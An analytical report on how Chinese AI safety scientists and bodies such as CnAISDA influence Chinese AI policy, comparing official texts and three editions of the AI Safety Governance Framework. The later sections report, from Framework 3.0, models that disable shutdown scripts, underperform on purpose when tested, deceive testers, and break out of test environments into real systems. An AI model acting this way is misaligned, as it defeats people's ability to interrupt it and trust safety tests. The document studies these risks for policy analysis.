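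Sources conflict on who signed the second version. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, then China's most famous AI developer, was "conspicuously absent". Concordia AI describes a website that listed five new companies alongside the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The website may have combined the signatories of both versions, in which case both accounts are right. The five newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, none of them a leading developer of frontier models. If DeepSeek did decline to sign again, that would suggest the government was not pressing companies very hard to take part.

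The commitments are voluntary. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the earlier international commitments made in Seoul, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

### Activity since the launch

CnAISDA played its first major public role since Paris at WAIC in July 2025, where it organised a three-hour session on development and safety. The session was the first of WAIC's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on AI safety. There, the head of CAICT warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT is a think tank under a ministry, so his warning was closer to an official one than a warning from Yao would have been, though it concerned misuse and not loss of control.

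The results were mixed by the standard that Singer and colleagues had set. Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, but Concordia AI found that his speech had changed little from the previous year's. Companies made new commitments, but these were voluntary. In October the three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA was so far "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". They added that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that China's leaders were focusing on frontier risks.

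Its known activities in 2026 have been similar. I-AIIG (2026) reports that in March, CnAISDA experts attended a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind IDAIS. The visitors presented research on international agreements to address extreme AI risks and on ways to verify compliance.

On 18 July, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. CnAISDA had evidently succeeded in engaging foreigners. Yao opened the meeting and named three categories of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion.

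Much of the meeting concerned model testing, work that CnAISDA lacked in 2025. Yao described safety benchmarks and automated evaluations by a Tsinghua team, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Lab presented a scheme for grading how well organisations handle AI safety. I-AIIG writes that CnAISDA will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but people at CnAISDA's member institutions did all the work presented in the keynote session. I-AIIG again describes CnAISDA as "representing China", and does not mention CnAISDA having its own staff or budget, or the authority to test a company's model before release.

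## How expert advice reaches Chinese decision-makers

To change what Chinese companies are allowed to build, the scientists behind CnAISDA have to get their ideas through China's domestic policy process, which is more open to outsiders than many foreigners assume. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the terms and requirements in finished AI rules back to the people who first proposed them.

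### Four layers where a proposal can fail

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. It starts with a change in the real world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Party ideology and Xi's priorities then determine whether officials see the change as a problem and which responses they will consider. In the third layer, the "world of ideas", scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue about what to do. Finally, Party and government bodies write the rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

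Scientists work mostly in the world of ideas, but a proposal can fail in any layer. One obstacle is that officials tend to act on harm they can already see, which makes it hard to win rules against a catastrophe that has not happened. The influential legal scholar Zhang Linghan presents this tendency as a strength, writing in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that Chinese regulators have stepped in when an application began to cause concrete social concerns, instead of regulating AI in the abstract.

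Other proposals are ruled out by ideology. According to Sheehan, no policy that goes against Xi's stated wishes will be considered. Xi wants China to lead the world in AI, so a general halt to frontier development would probably fail at this stage, while mandatory safety tests might survive. In the world of ideas, the scientists then compete with companies and with colleagues who disagree with them.

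Foreigners often overestimate Xi's personal role. In 2023 Sheehan found that state media had not described Xi as directing AI rules, although they often describe him that way in other areas, and that many provisions came from think tanks and academics. The scientists might therefore obtain a modest rule without convincing Xi that AI is dangerous, but a demand as drastic as the mandatory shutdowns in the first IDAIS statement would almost certainly require convincing him.

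Scientists would also need a ministry to champion their proposal. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) worked on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes for several years before December 2020, when the Party's Central Committee put both on a long list of matters that needed regulation. The first binding rules followed about a year later. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, calls this a success for the CAC's "policy entrepreneurship", meaning its work to get an idea adopted as policy.

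The Party's July 2024 call for oversight of AI *anquan* seemed to give the scientists a similar opening. But about nine months later, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk judged that it had "yet to bear any substantive fruit". One difference may be that in 2020 a powerful agency was waiting to write the rules.

Sheehan built his model from rules on online content, the CAC's speciality. He doubted that the CAC would keep its lead if regulation moved to frontier research, so rules about loss of control might be made through a different process.

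### The channels of advice

The CAC has long experience of controlling content but limited technical and legal expertise in AI, and Sheehan reports that it may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Most comment informally, attend workshops or write commissioned reports. A few draft parts of the text, sometimes as members of a formal drafting group. Drafting is probably the most valuable kind of access, because a sentence already in the text stays there unless somebody objects.

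Officials decide which experts to consult, and even a computer scientist with a Turing Award is not guaranteed to be asked. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has over a dozen bureaus, and the head of the bureau in charge may rely on experts he already knows, or prefer lawyers to engineers.

The bureau's draft then goes to the rest of the CAC, to other ministries, to the public for comment, and back to the ministries before publication. At each step, somebody can remove an expert's sentence or add a new one. For example, the final rules on recommendation algorithms ban using the algorithms for monopolistic practices, but the draft did not. Sheehan thinks China's antitrust authority probably asked for the ban in return for signing the rules.

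Expert committees are easier for foreigners to observe, but they generally have no more influence than the ministry they serve. The Ministry of Science and Technology, whose AI governance committee Xue chairs, did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. It was only one of seven agencies that signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

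Commissioned reports are the hardest channel to assess because outsiders seldom see them. Membership of the drafting groups is often private too, although some scholars publicize their roles. Outside accounts therefore probably overstate the influence of those scholars.

Standards bodies attract less attention, but experts there can turn a vague principle into a test that a company has to pass. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which later organised the companies' *anquan* pledge, to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT and two academic institutions led the committee. By 2020 the alliance was offering to certify news recommendation systems against the committee's draft requirements, well before the CAC issued binding rules.

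A draft standard of October 2023 required that less than 4 per cent of each training dataset be objectionable and that over 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. Its drafters belonged to TC260, the committee that later issued the AI Safety Governance Framework. Scientists who fear loss of control want similar numerical limits for dangerous capabilities. The draft showed that China could write such limits, though it applied them to sensitive topics such as ideology and politics.

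Experts can also lecture China's leaders in person. The best-known lectures are to the Politburo, but the Standing Committee of the legislature has also invited experts, including Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Unusually, a translation of his lecture is public, titled *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. The legislature would have to pass any comprehensive AI law. But *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that China delayed its plans for one, so lectures to the legislature have less to influence.

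### Delivery riders and chatbots

Food delivery is the best example of scholars winning tighter limits on companies. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying delivery riders, whose routes and deadlines were set by algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long article about riders who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to meet those deadlines. The article went viral and state media joined the criticism. The following July the State Council told platforms to improve their algorithms, and the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for riders' pay and rest.

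Advisers who worked on those rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to the protections. But the sociologists had advantages that the IDAIS scientists lack. They could point to actual deaths, the public was angry, and the leadership was already punishing large technology companies.

The generative AI rules of 2023 are the best-documented case of experts changing an AI regulation, and the experts pushed to loosen it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It would have required companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and the accuracy of their models' answers. No developer could meet that standard, because language models learn from huge amounts of text and often invent facts.

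Singer and Sheehan describe the reaction to the draft rules as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", echoing the old Party line.

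The CAC and six other agencies published the final version on 13 July. According to the law firm Cooley (2023), it dropped the restrictions on profiling users and the requirement to check their real identities. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) reports that the agencies also greatly weakened the accuracy requirement and a three-month deadline for adjusting models that had produced banned content. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, notes that the rules did not apply to organisations that developed generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

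This last change matters most for the scientists' concerns. IDAIS signatories wanted governments to supervise powerful models before release, partly because a model might be dangerous while its developer is still testing it. The final rules do not cover a laboratory that trains such a model only for its own use. The drafters were thinking about what the public would read, so they had little reason to worry about a model that nobody outside the laboratory could use.

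The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) write that the agencies revised the rules substantially in response to public feedback, and Singer and Sheehan find many of the experts' suggestions in the final text. But the leaders had their own reasons to relax the rules. Growth had been unusually weak, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent that June, and American chip controls seemed to threaten the whole industry. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, note that the final text came out a day after Premier Li Qiang had encouraged the big technology companies. The NDRC, which focuses on growth, was the second signatory, after the CAC.

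The leaders might have relaxed the rules even if every scholar had stayed silent. The experts probably had more influence over which clauses changed than over the decision to change them.

They also did little to weaken political control. Companies still had to register their algorithms, and Sheehan reports that regulators began refusing to accept registrations until they were satisfied with a model's *anquan*. A simple filing system came to work much like a licence, and in principle regulators could also use it to hold back a dangerous model.

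In both cases, scholars succeeded when their advice matched something the leadership already wanted. Leaders wanted to discipline the platforms in 2021 and to help AI companies catch up in 2023. If this pattern holds, the scientists should find it easier to get tests added to the existing registration system than to win a pause in development. But these are only two cases, and both are successes. Rejected advice leaves fewer traces, so we don't know how often scholars gave advice that matched the leadership's goals and still failed.

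### The Politburo's two study sessions on AI

Politburo study sessions bring a scientist closer to China's top leaders than any other known channel. The Politburo has held one roughly every six weeks under Xi. According to ChinaTalk's contributor, a session lasts about two hours and an academic expert usually speaks for most of it. Xi then gives a speech, and Xinhua publishes a summary, or readout, that is almost entirely about his remarks.

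The lecturer has little freedom. Party officials choose the expert and shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities, with up to three rehearsals. One lecturer said in 2013 that preparing took him more than three months. The contributor concludes that the sessions mostly serve to broadcast the leader's views. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's collection of comments, thinks they also give experts an important chance to inform the leadership. Even a well-rehearsed lecture may teach a Politburo member something about AI, but a scientist could hardly use it to give Xi a warning he did not expect.

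Only two sessions have dealt with AI. The comparison below uses translated readouts of both, DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) and Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Stated topic | The current state and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
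| Xi on risk | China should analyse and prevent "potential risks" | AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Safeguards Xi asked for | Research on legal, ethical and social issues; better laws and ethical principles | Faster work on laws and ethical criteria; systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Aim in both years | AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same phrase in Chinese |

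Xi's language on risk was clearly stronger in 2025, but he said much more about development. He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to spread AI through industry, science and education. He called AI an "unprecedented opportunity" before warning of its risks in the same sentence.

Specialists writing for DigiChina disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer called the warning Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018, and noted that the readout does not mention language models or human-level AI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", but thought Xi was amplifying an existing policy. Xi did not name any particular risk, so it is unclear whether he meant runaway AI, mass unemployment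 or political content.

A ChinaTalk contributor writes that Yao's and Xue's ideas "clearly" resonate with China's top leaders. The main evidence is Xi's request for early-warning systems, which resembles the "early warning" proposal CnAISDA presented in Paris two months earlier. Xue has certainly had access to those leaders, having lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management.

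But this language is also routine in Chinese emergency planning. Sheehan notes that the Party's July 2024 decision had already called for monitoring and early warning of biological risks. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the national emergency plan revised in February 2025 and in the 2021 ethical norms. The norms came from Xue's committee, so Xue may have had some influence. The simplest explanation is that Xi's speechwriters applied standard emergency measures to AI. That is still encouraging for the scientists, because it suggests that officials now see AI as a possible source of emergencies.

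Singer saw another possible link to the scientists in Xi's remark that AI could be an "international public good", and thought the idea came from documents such as the IDAIS statement from Venice. ChinaTalk's contributor is more doubtful, because Xue and the other signatories had called AI *safety* a public good, while Xi was talking about AI itself and helping poorer countries acquire it. Even if Xi's speechwriters borrowed the phrase from the scientists, they did not apply it to safety.

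Whatever the source of Xi's words, provincial leaders across China quickly declared their support for his directives, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. The directives gave them far more guidance on chips and industry than on emergencies, because Xi did not say who should build the early-warning systems or what should trigger a warning.

### Gao Wen and the leaders' choice of experts

Gao Wen's career shows why it matters when a scientist had access to leaders and when he expressed an opinion. He lectured the Politburo in 2018 and also sat on a committee that advised on carrying out the national AI plan. In 2021 he and several colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They described how such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence. Sheehan quotes their conclusion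 that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people take sufficient countermeasures. But at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2024, Gao called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility.

Gao's paper came out three years after his lecture, so the Party officials who chose him could not have read it, and nothing in the 2018 readout suggests that he discussed an intelligence explosion. The lecture and the paper therefore don't show that China's leaders heard a warning of catastrophe from their own chosen expert. ChinaTalk's contributor comes close to drawing that conclusion, observing that both Politburo lecturers "have been vocal on potential risks" and comparing Xi's experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

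Gao's remark in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that he changed his mind. In 2021 he wrote about what would happen if a self-improving system appeared without safeguards, while in 2024 he was discussing when such a system might appear. Someone can consistently believe both that such a system would be disastrous without safeguards and that it is decades away. An official who accepted both views would have good reason to fund research on safeguards but little reason to slow down a Chinese company this year. This makes it harder to infer policy from warnings, because an adviser who agrees with Yao about the danger may still give the government very different advice.

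Zheng Nanning, the second lecturer, is also a poor match for Bengio. He is best known for work on computer vision and pattern recognition. He has called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology has caused disasters. But according to the ChinaTalk profile, he has long described giving machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect" as one of the field's three great challenges, a goal many scientists who warn of extinction would regard as dangerous.

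Yao, whom Xi had praised in 2024, would have been an obvious choice if Party officials had wanted a lecture on losing control of AI in April 2025. Their choice of Zheng instead is slight evidence that runaway AI was not the main subject of the session, though they may have chosen him for ordinary reasons, such as his work on robotics, which fits China's industrial plans.

### Professors and executives

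Sheehan wrote in 2024 that senior academics often have a stronger voice in Chinese policy debates than their American counterparts, while Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape those debates in public. Both Politburo lecturers on AI were professors, and academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. If Sheehan is right, a warning from Yao or Xue should count for more in Beijing than a similar one would in Washington.

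But Chinese companies were influencing AI rules well before 2025. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unfair name for AI-generated media and suggested "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before then, but within two years the CAC had put it in the title of a draft regulation. The CAC also adopted Tencent's much broader definition, which brought AI-generated text under the rules and may have led to more regulation than Tencent wanted. Baidu's lobbying in 2023 is another example. Both cases are consistent with Sheehan's account, because he was writing about public debate and companies can do much of their persuading in private.

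Executives gained still more access to China's leaders after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, so professors were not the leaders' only source of advice on AI. Singer and Sheehan report that the leaders invited prominent figures in AI to high-level Party meetings, and suggest that company leaders gained a direct way to influence top policymakers. Four days after Zheng's lecture, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator that housed more than 100 AI businesses. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) reports that he urged the city to take the lead in AI development and governance.

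The same success brought the companies under closer control. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that the authorities in DeepSeek's home province screened its potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly had to surrender their passports because they might know state secrets. A company under such control can tell officials what it needs, such as chips and money, but it would find it hard to argue with them. Yao may have less regular contact with the leadership than DeepSeek does, but he can tell an audience in Shanghai that AI might eliminate humanity without losing his job.

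The companies' new access probably makes it harder for the scientists to get costly safety rules adopted, because developers usually want fewer obligations. But Singer and Sheehan also expect Chinese AI companies to become more reluctant to depart from the Party's unspoken preferences, including on frontier safety, where they previously had wide latitude. If so, developers will take loss of control about as seriously as they believe the leadership does, and official documents are one of the few places they can look for clues to the leadership's view.

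## Whether the scientists' warnings appear in official texts

By the autumn of 2026, much of the scientists' vocabulary appeared in official documents. Xi insists that people must always keep control of AI, and a standards committee guided by the CAC describes models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down. But the most detailed descriptions of the danger come from bodies with relatively little authority, and some of the wording is older than the scientists' joint warnings.

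### "Always under human control"

The phrase goes back to September 2021, when the expert committee under Xue issued six ethical norms, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific worries about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy debates. It was only a hint, because the same wording could apply to a self-driving car, and a reader could agree with it without imagining a machine that resists control.

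Zhang Jun's speech to the Security Council in July 2023, which used the phrase "runaway wild horse", was more vivid than the norms. It also has more authority, because an ambassador states his government's position. But Zhang was speaking to foreign governments and arguing for regulation, not predicting a disaster.

In October 2023, Xi used the norms' wording in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. In Sheehan's view, this turned a ministry document's language into a principle that the top leadership endorsed.

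Xi's Initiative also kept the older official formula. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks, quotes its call for steady improvement in the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. In earlier years "controllable" had probably meant China's sovereign control over the technology. "Under human control" fits the scientists' fear better because it contrasts people with AI. But the drafters may have seen it as a version of "controllable" that foreigners would accept more easily.

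The Party also has its own reasons to want AI under human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Leaders who have spent their careers keeping everything important under the Party's control have little need for scientists to alert them to this danger.

A few weeks after Xi introduced the Initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented it at the summit. A government's signature is more formal than an ambassador's speech. But the declaration was a joint text with 28 other parties, so its focus on frontier risks shows only what China was willing to accept, which may differ from what it would have written alone. China also had diplomatic reasons to sign, whatever it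 thought of those risks.

Xi was still using the phrase at the World AI Conference in July 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he made the same point to Donald Trump that autumn. Human control is clearly a settled part of the official line. But in the passages that foreign reports quote, Xi does not explain how people might lose control.

The older formula has also survived, and Chinese officials evidently see no need to choose between it and the newer language about losing control. On 15 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and, in the same statement, promised to "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

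### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI *anquan*. The Central Committee uses this meeting to set economic and social policy for roughly the next five years, and only a speech by Xi has comparable authority. The call probably refers to large-scale threats to the public, but it is a single phrase, and the Party's later explanations of it differ.

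An official explainer published with the decision mentions AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". According to Sheehan, it does not refer explicitly to the dangers that worry Western specialists in frontier AI. A later opinion article in the People's Daily comes much closer to doing so. Its author stresses the risks of large models and calls for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

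The Party issued the explainer to accompany the decision, so it should count for more than the opinion article, which is closer to the scientists' concerns. The explainer is only weak evidence against the scientists' influence, because a text for general readers would naturally mention jobs and privacy first. The drafters may also have kept the clause vague so that ministries could decide later what to regulate.

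### Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Two months after the plenum, on 9 September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published the first edition of its framework. The idea of runaway AI appears in three editions of the framework and changes considerably across them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts uncontrollable AI last on its list of risks, as the third of three "ethical risks" after discrimination and AI's effects on the traditional social order, such as changing views of employment and fertility. It describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The official English text says "there is a risk of" this. The Chinese text seems more cautious, since The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026),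 a Reuters report, gives the meaning as "could not be ruled out". Elsewhere in the same edition of the framework, "loss of control" means an ordinary breakdown, for example in a transport or energy system after misuse or an attack.

The drafters of the second edition, published on 15 September 2025, wrote that such a crisis might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, according to Reuters. AI might then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The drafters also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer found that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and includes a proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations.

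Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new edition had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and gave AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour as an example. Reuters found a commentary on the CAC's website that linked the new principle to threats to human survival and the possibility of "AI breaking loose". China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab, perhaps in the same commentary, called the aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in thinking. The CAC was evidently content for Chinese readers to interpret the framework this way, although a commentary is not a regulator's decision.

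TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition, no longer places all of the danger in the future. Its preface describes a "self-accelerating trend" already under way, in which AI models optimise and recursively improve themselves. The framework also lists misbehaving models among the technical faults of AI itself. A model may obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, hide its real abilities, deceive its testers or refuse instructions.

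A separate box gives examples, which the drafters attribute to reports from the AI industry. Some models, told to shut down, kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and intruded into real outside systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder for people to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. The IDAIS signatories said something very similar in Shanghai in July 2025.

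The drafters made smaller changes too. In 2024 they promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and in 2026 they added risks to "human survival and development" to that sentence. They also want to study agreed principles for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks", and the principle on loss of control now ends with the words "always under human control". Scholars had long discussed extinction, while officials used milder language. An official body has now come close to mentioning it, though in a general phrase and not as a forecast.

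These passages are a small part of a long document. The drafters call the promotion of innovative AI development the "first priority". In the same chapter that discusses models that resist shutdown, they classify foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, notes that the list also covers threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second edition and could not tell how the Party ranked them.

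Publicity for the third edition mostly covered more ordinary problems. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, quotes staff from two of the bodies that helped draft it. Wang Zhiwei worried about the lack of routine tests for poisoned training data and for hidden flaws in open-source components. Li Yangchun discussed how to combine companies' own tests with outside checks and official inspections. Neither mentioned self-improving AI in the remarks quoted, although a short news report may have left out a great deal.

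### Authors, audience and legal force

TC260 issued all three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, but it did not always organise the drafting. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* credits the first edition to TC260, which gathered comments from across the AI community. The CAC's announcement names the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) as the organiser of the second, as does Jiang (2025) in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*. TC260 organised the third, and the release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the participating institutions. The CAC guided the project, and OhmyNews reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies helped to write the third edition.

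None of these accounts names Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin or Zeng as a drafter, though they could still have contributed. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in the second edition include technical bodies close to the government, research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and an individual could have worked on the text through any of them. If an IDAIS signatory did take part, it was more likely someone from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab than one of the famous professors, because those institutions routinely work on standards and model testing.

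No edition of the framework is binding. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster CCTV, the interviewer describes the third edition as guidance, not mandatory law. The guest, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, agrees but adds that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. He also thinks companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers.

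Such guidance can later become binding. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards were complete and in effect by October 2025. The ones they mention cover labelling AI-generated content, a long-standing interest of the CAC. Reuters reports that China has since begun turning its loss-of-control principles into more specific rules for AI agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the same report, a May 2026 policy treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents, and China has started drafting a mandatory standard for their safety.

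Commentators disagree about whom the framework is for. Thorbecke says the English version of the third edition is "clearly aimed" at Western audiences. Sheehan and Singer think the second edition was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They note that officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China announced a different AI initiative.

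Sheehan and Singer have the better argument. The earlier editions also had official English versions, so translating the third was not a special message for the West. Its release shortly before Xi's meeting with Trump also means little, because all three editions came out during the annual cybersecurity week in September. The drafters surely knew that foreigners would read them. But the framework includes a plan for domestic standards, which a document intended only to reassure foreigners would not need, so it is better evidence of real official concern than the Bletchley signature.

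### Did the scientists supply the wording?

If the scientists were the source of an official phrase, they must have expressed the idea first, and somebody must have put it into the text. The table compares each official text with the latest joint statement or paper that preceded it.

| Official text | Authority | Latest earlier joint warning | Signatory with a known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | Expert committee of one ministry | None | Xue, as chair |
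| Zhang Jun's speech, July 2023 | Statement of China's position abroad | Extinction sentence, May 2023 | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi | Extinction sentence, May 2023 | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Government signature on a joint text | IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | None |
| Third Plenum clause, July 2024 | Central Committee | *Science* paper, May 2024 | None |
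| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Expert body under CAC guidance | *Science* paper, May 2024 | None |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Expert bodies under CAC guidance | IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | None |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Xi | IDAIS London, April 2026 | None |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Expert bodies under CAC guidance | IDAIS London, April 2026 | None |

Xue is the only signatory with a documented role in any of the official texts. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, the only one of those texts that came before all the joint warnings, but we do not know whether he wrote the sentence on human control. If he did help give Xi the phrase, he did so as a ministry's adviser on ethics, two years before he signed a paper about extinction.

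Nobody has documented how the phrase got from the committee to Xi. Sheehan observes that the Initiative echoed the norms, and the wording is so similar that the Initiative's drafters may well have worked from the earlier text. But they could also have adapted the older word "controllable" or borrowed from foreigners, since diplomats had argued for years about "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in UN talks in which China took part. "Human control" also suits a country promoting its own plan for global rules, because hardly any government would object to it. The extinction paper and the first IDAIS meeting probably came too late to have affected the Initiative, since they date from the same month.

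Zhang Jun's speech could have been influenced by the extinction sentence of May 2023, and Zeng, who had signed that sentence, spoke at the same Security Council briefing. But the sentence had been reported around the world, so any diplomat preparing for a debate on AI that summer would have come across the idea of runaway machines without help from Chinese scientists. The Bletchley wording can be explained without any Chinese source, because Britain had called the summit to discuss frontier risks.

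The plenum clause is too short to compare with anything the scientists wrote. According to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), the *Science* paper appeared on 20 May 2024. That was less than two months before the plenum, and the Party's plan for the next five years was presumably well advanced by then. The IDAIS statement from Beijing that March is a slightly more likely source for the clause, and the scientists' earlier lectures and private advice are more likely still. But the drafters may simply have been updating a list of public dangers that already included food, drugs and disease.

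Six months after the IDAIS signatories proposed their red lines in Beijing, TC260's drafters included two of the same dangers, self-replication and the pursuit of power, in the first edition of the framework. But their passage on uncontrollable AI also includes self-awareness, which is not one of the red lines, and leaves out deception and self-improvement. The drafters may have drawn loosely on the Beijing statement, though scientists around the world had discussed these ideas for years, so they could have found them elsewhere.

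The "leap" in the second edition has even less to do with the latest IDAIS statement. The signatories in Shanghai in July 2025 were concerned with systems that already undermined human control, whereas TC260's drafters imagined a sudden jump in intelligence. The closest Chinese precedent is Gao Wen's 2021 paper on an "intelligence explosion". Gao is a plausible source because he has advised the government at a high level. However, there is no evidence that the drafters used his paper, and the idea was familiar abroad long before it.

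Events probably best explain the third edition. The most recent IDAIS meeting, which Tsinghua AIR dates to 17–19 April 2026, was mainly about attacks by terrorists and criminals, but TC260's examples of models that break out of test environments resemble that summer's news. In July, for instance, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 1 September, two weeks before the edition's release, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance over models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. The Standard reports this warning but adds that Chinese policymakers generally consider AI governable.

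The scientists and the officials were reacting to the same kind of evidence, so we would expect them to use similar words even if they had never met. Still, the scientists may have helped officials understand that evidence. An official who had heard Yao warn for years that models would deceive people might take a news report about deceptive models more seriously. Outsiders can't separate this influence from the effect of the news itself.

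The third edition's phrase about agreed principles for catastrophic risks is the one that sounds most like the scientists. IDAIS had asked for international red lines since 2024, and at its launch CnAISDA called for agreement on thresholds that would give early warning of catastrophe. I-AIIG and Yao's institute had organised that launch with official support, so the idea had at least one known path into government circles. This match is closer than the others in both substance and timing, but it does not show that the scientists influenced the text, because Chinese diplomats often call for consensus on almost every subject.

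We know much more about how these phrases spread within the Party-state. TC260 presented the first edition of the framework as a way to implement Xi's Initiative. The third edition's principle on loss of control repeats the list of safeguards from the Politburo's April 2025 study session. Treating every official text since October 2023 as a separate sign of concern would therefore mean counting Xi's words several times.

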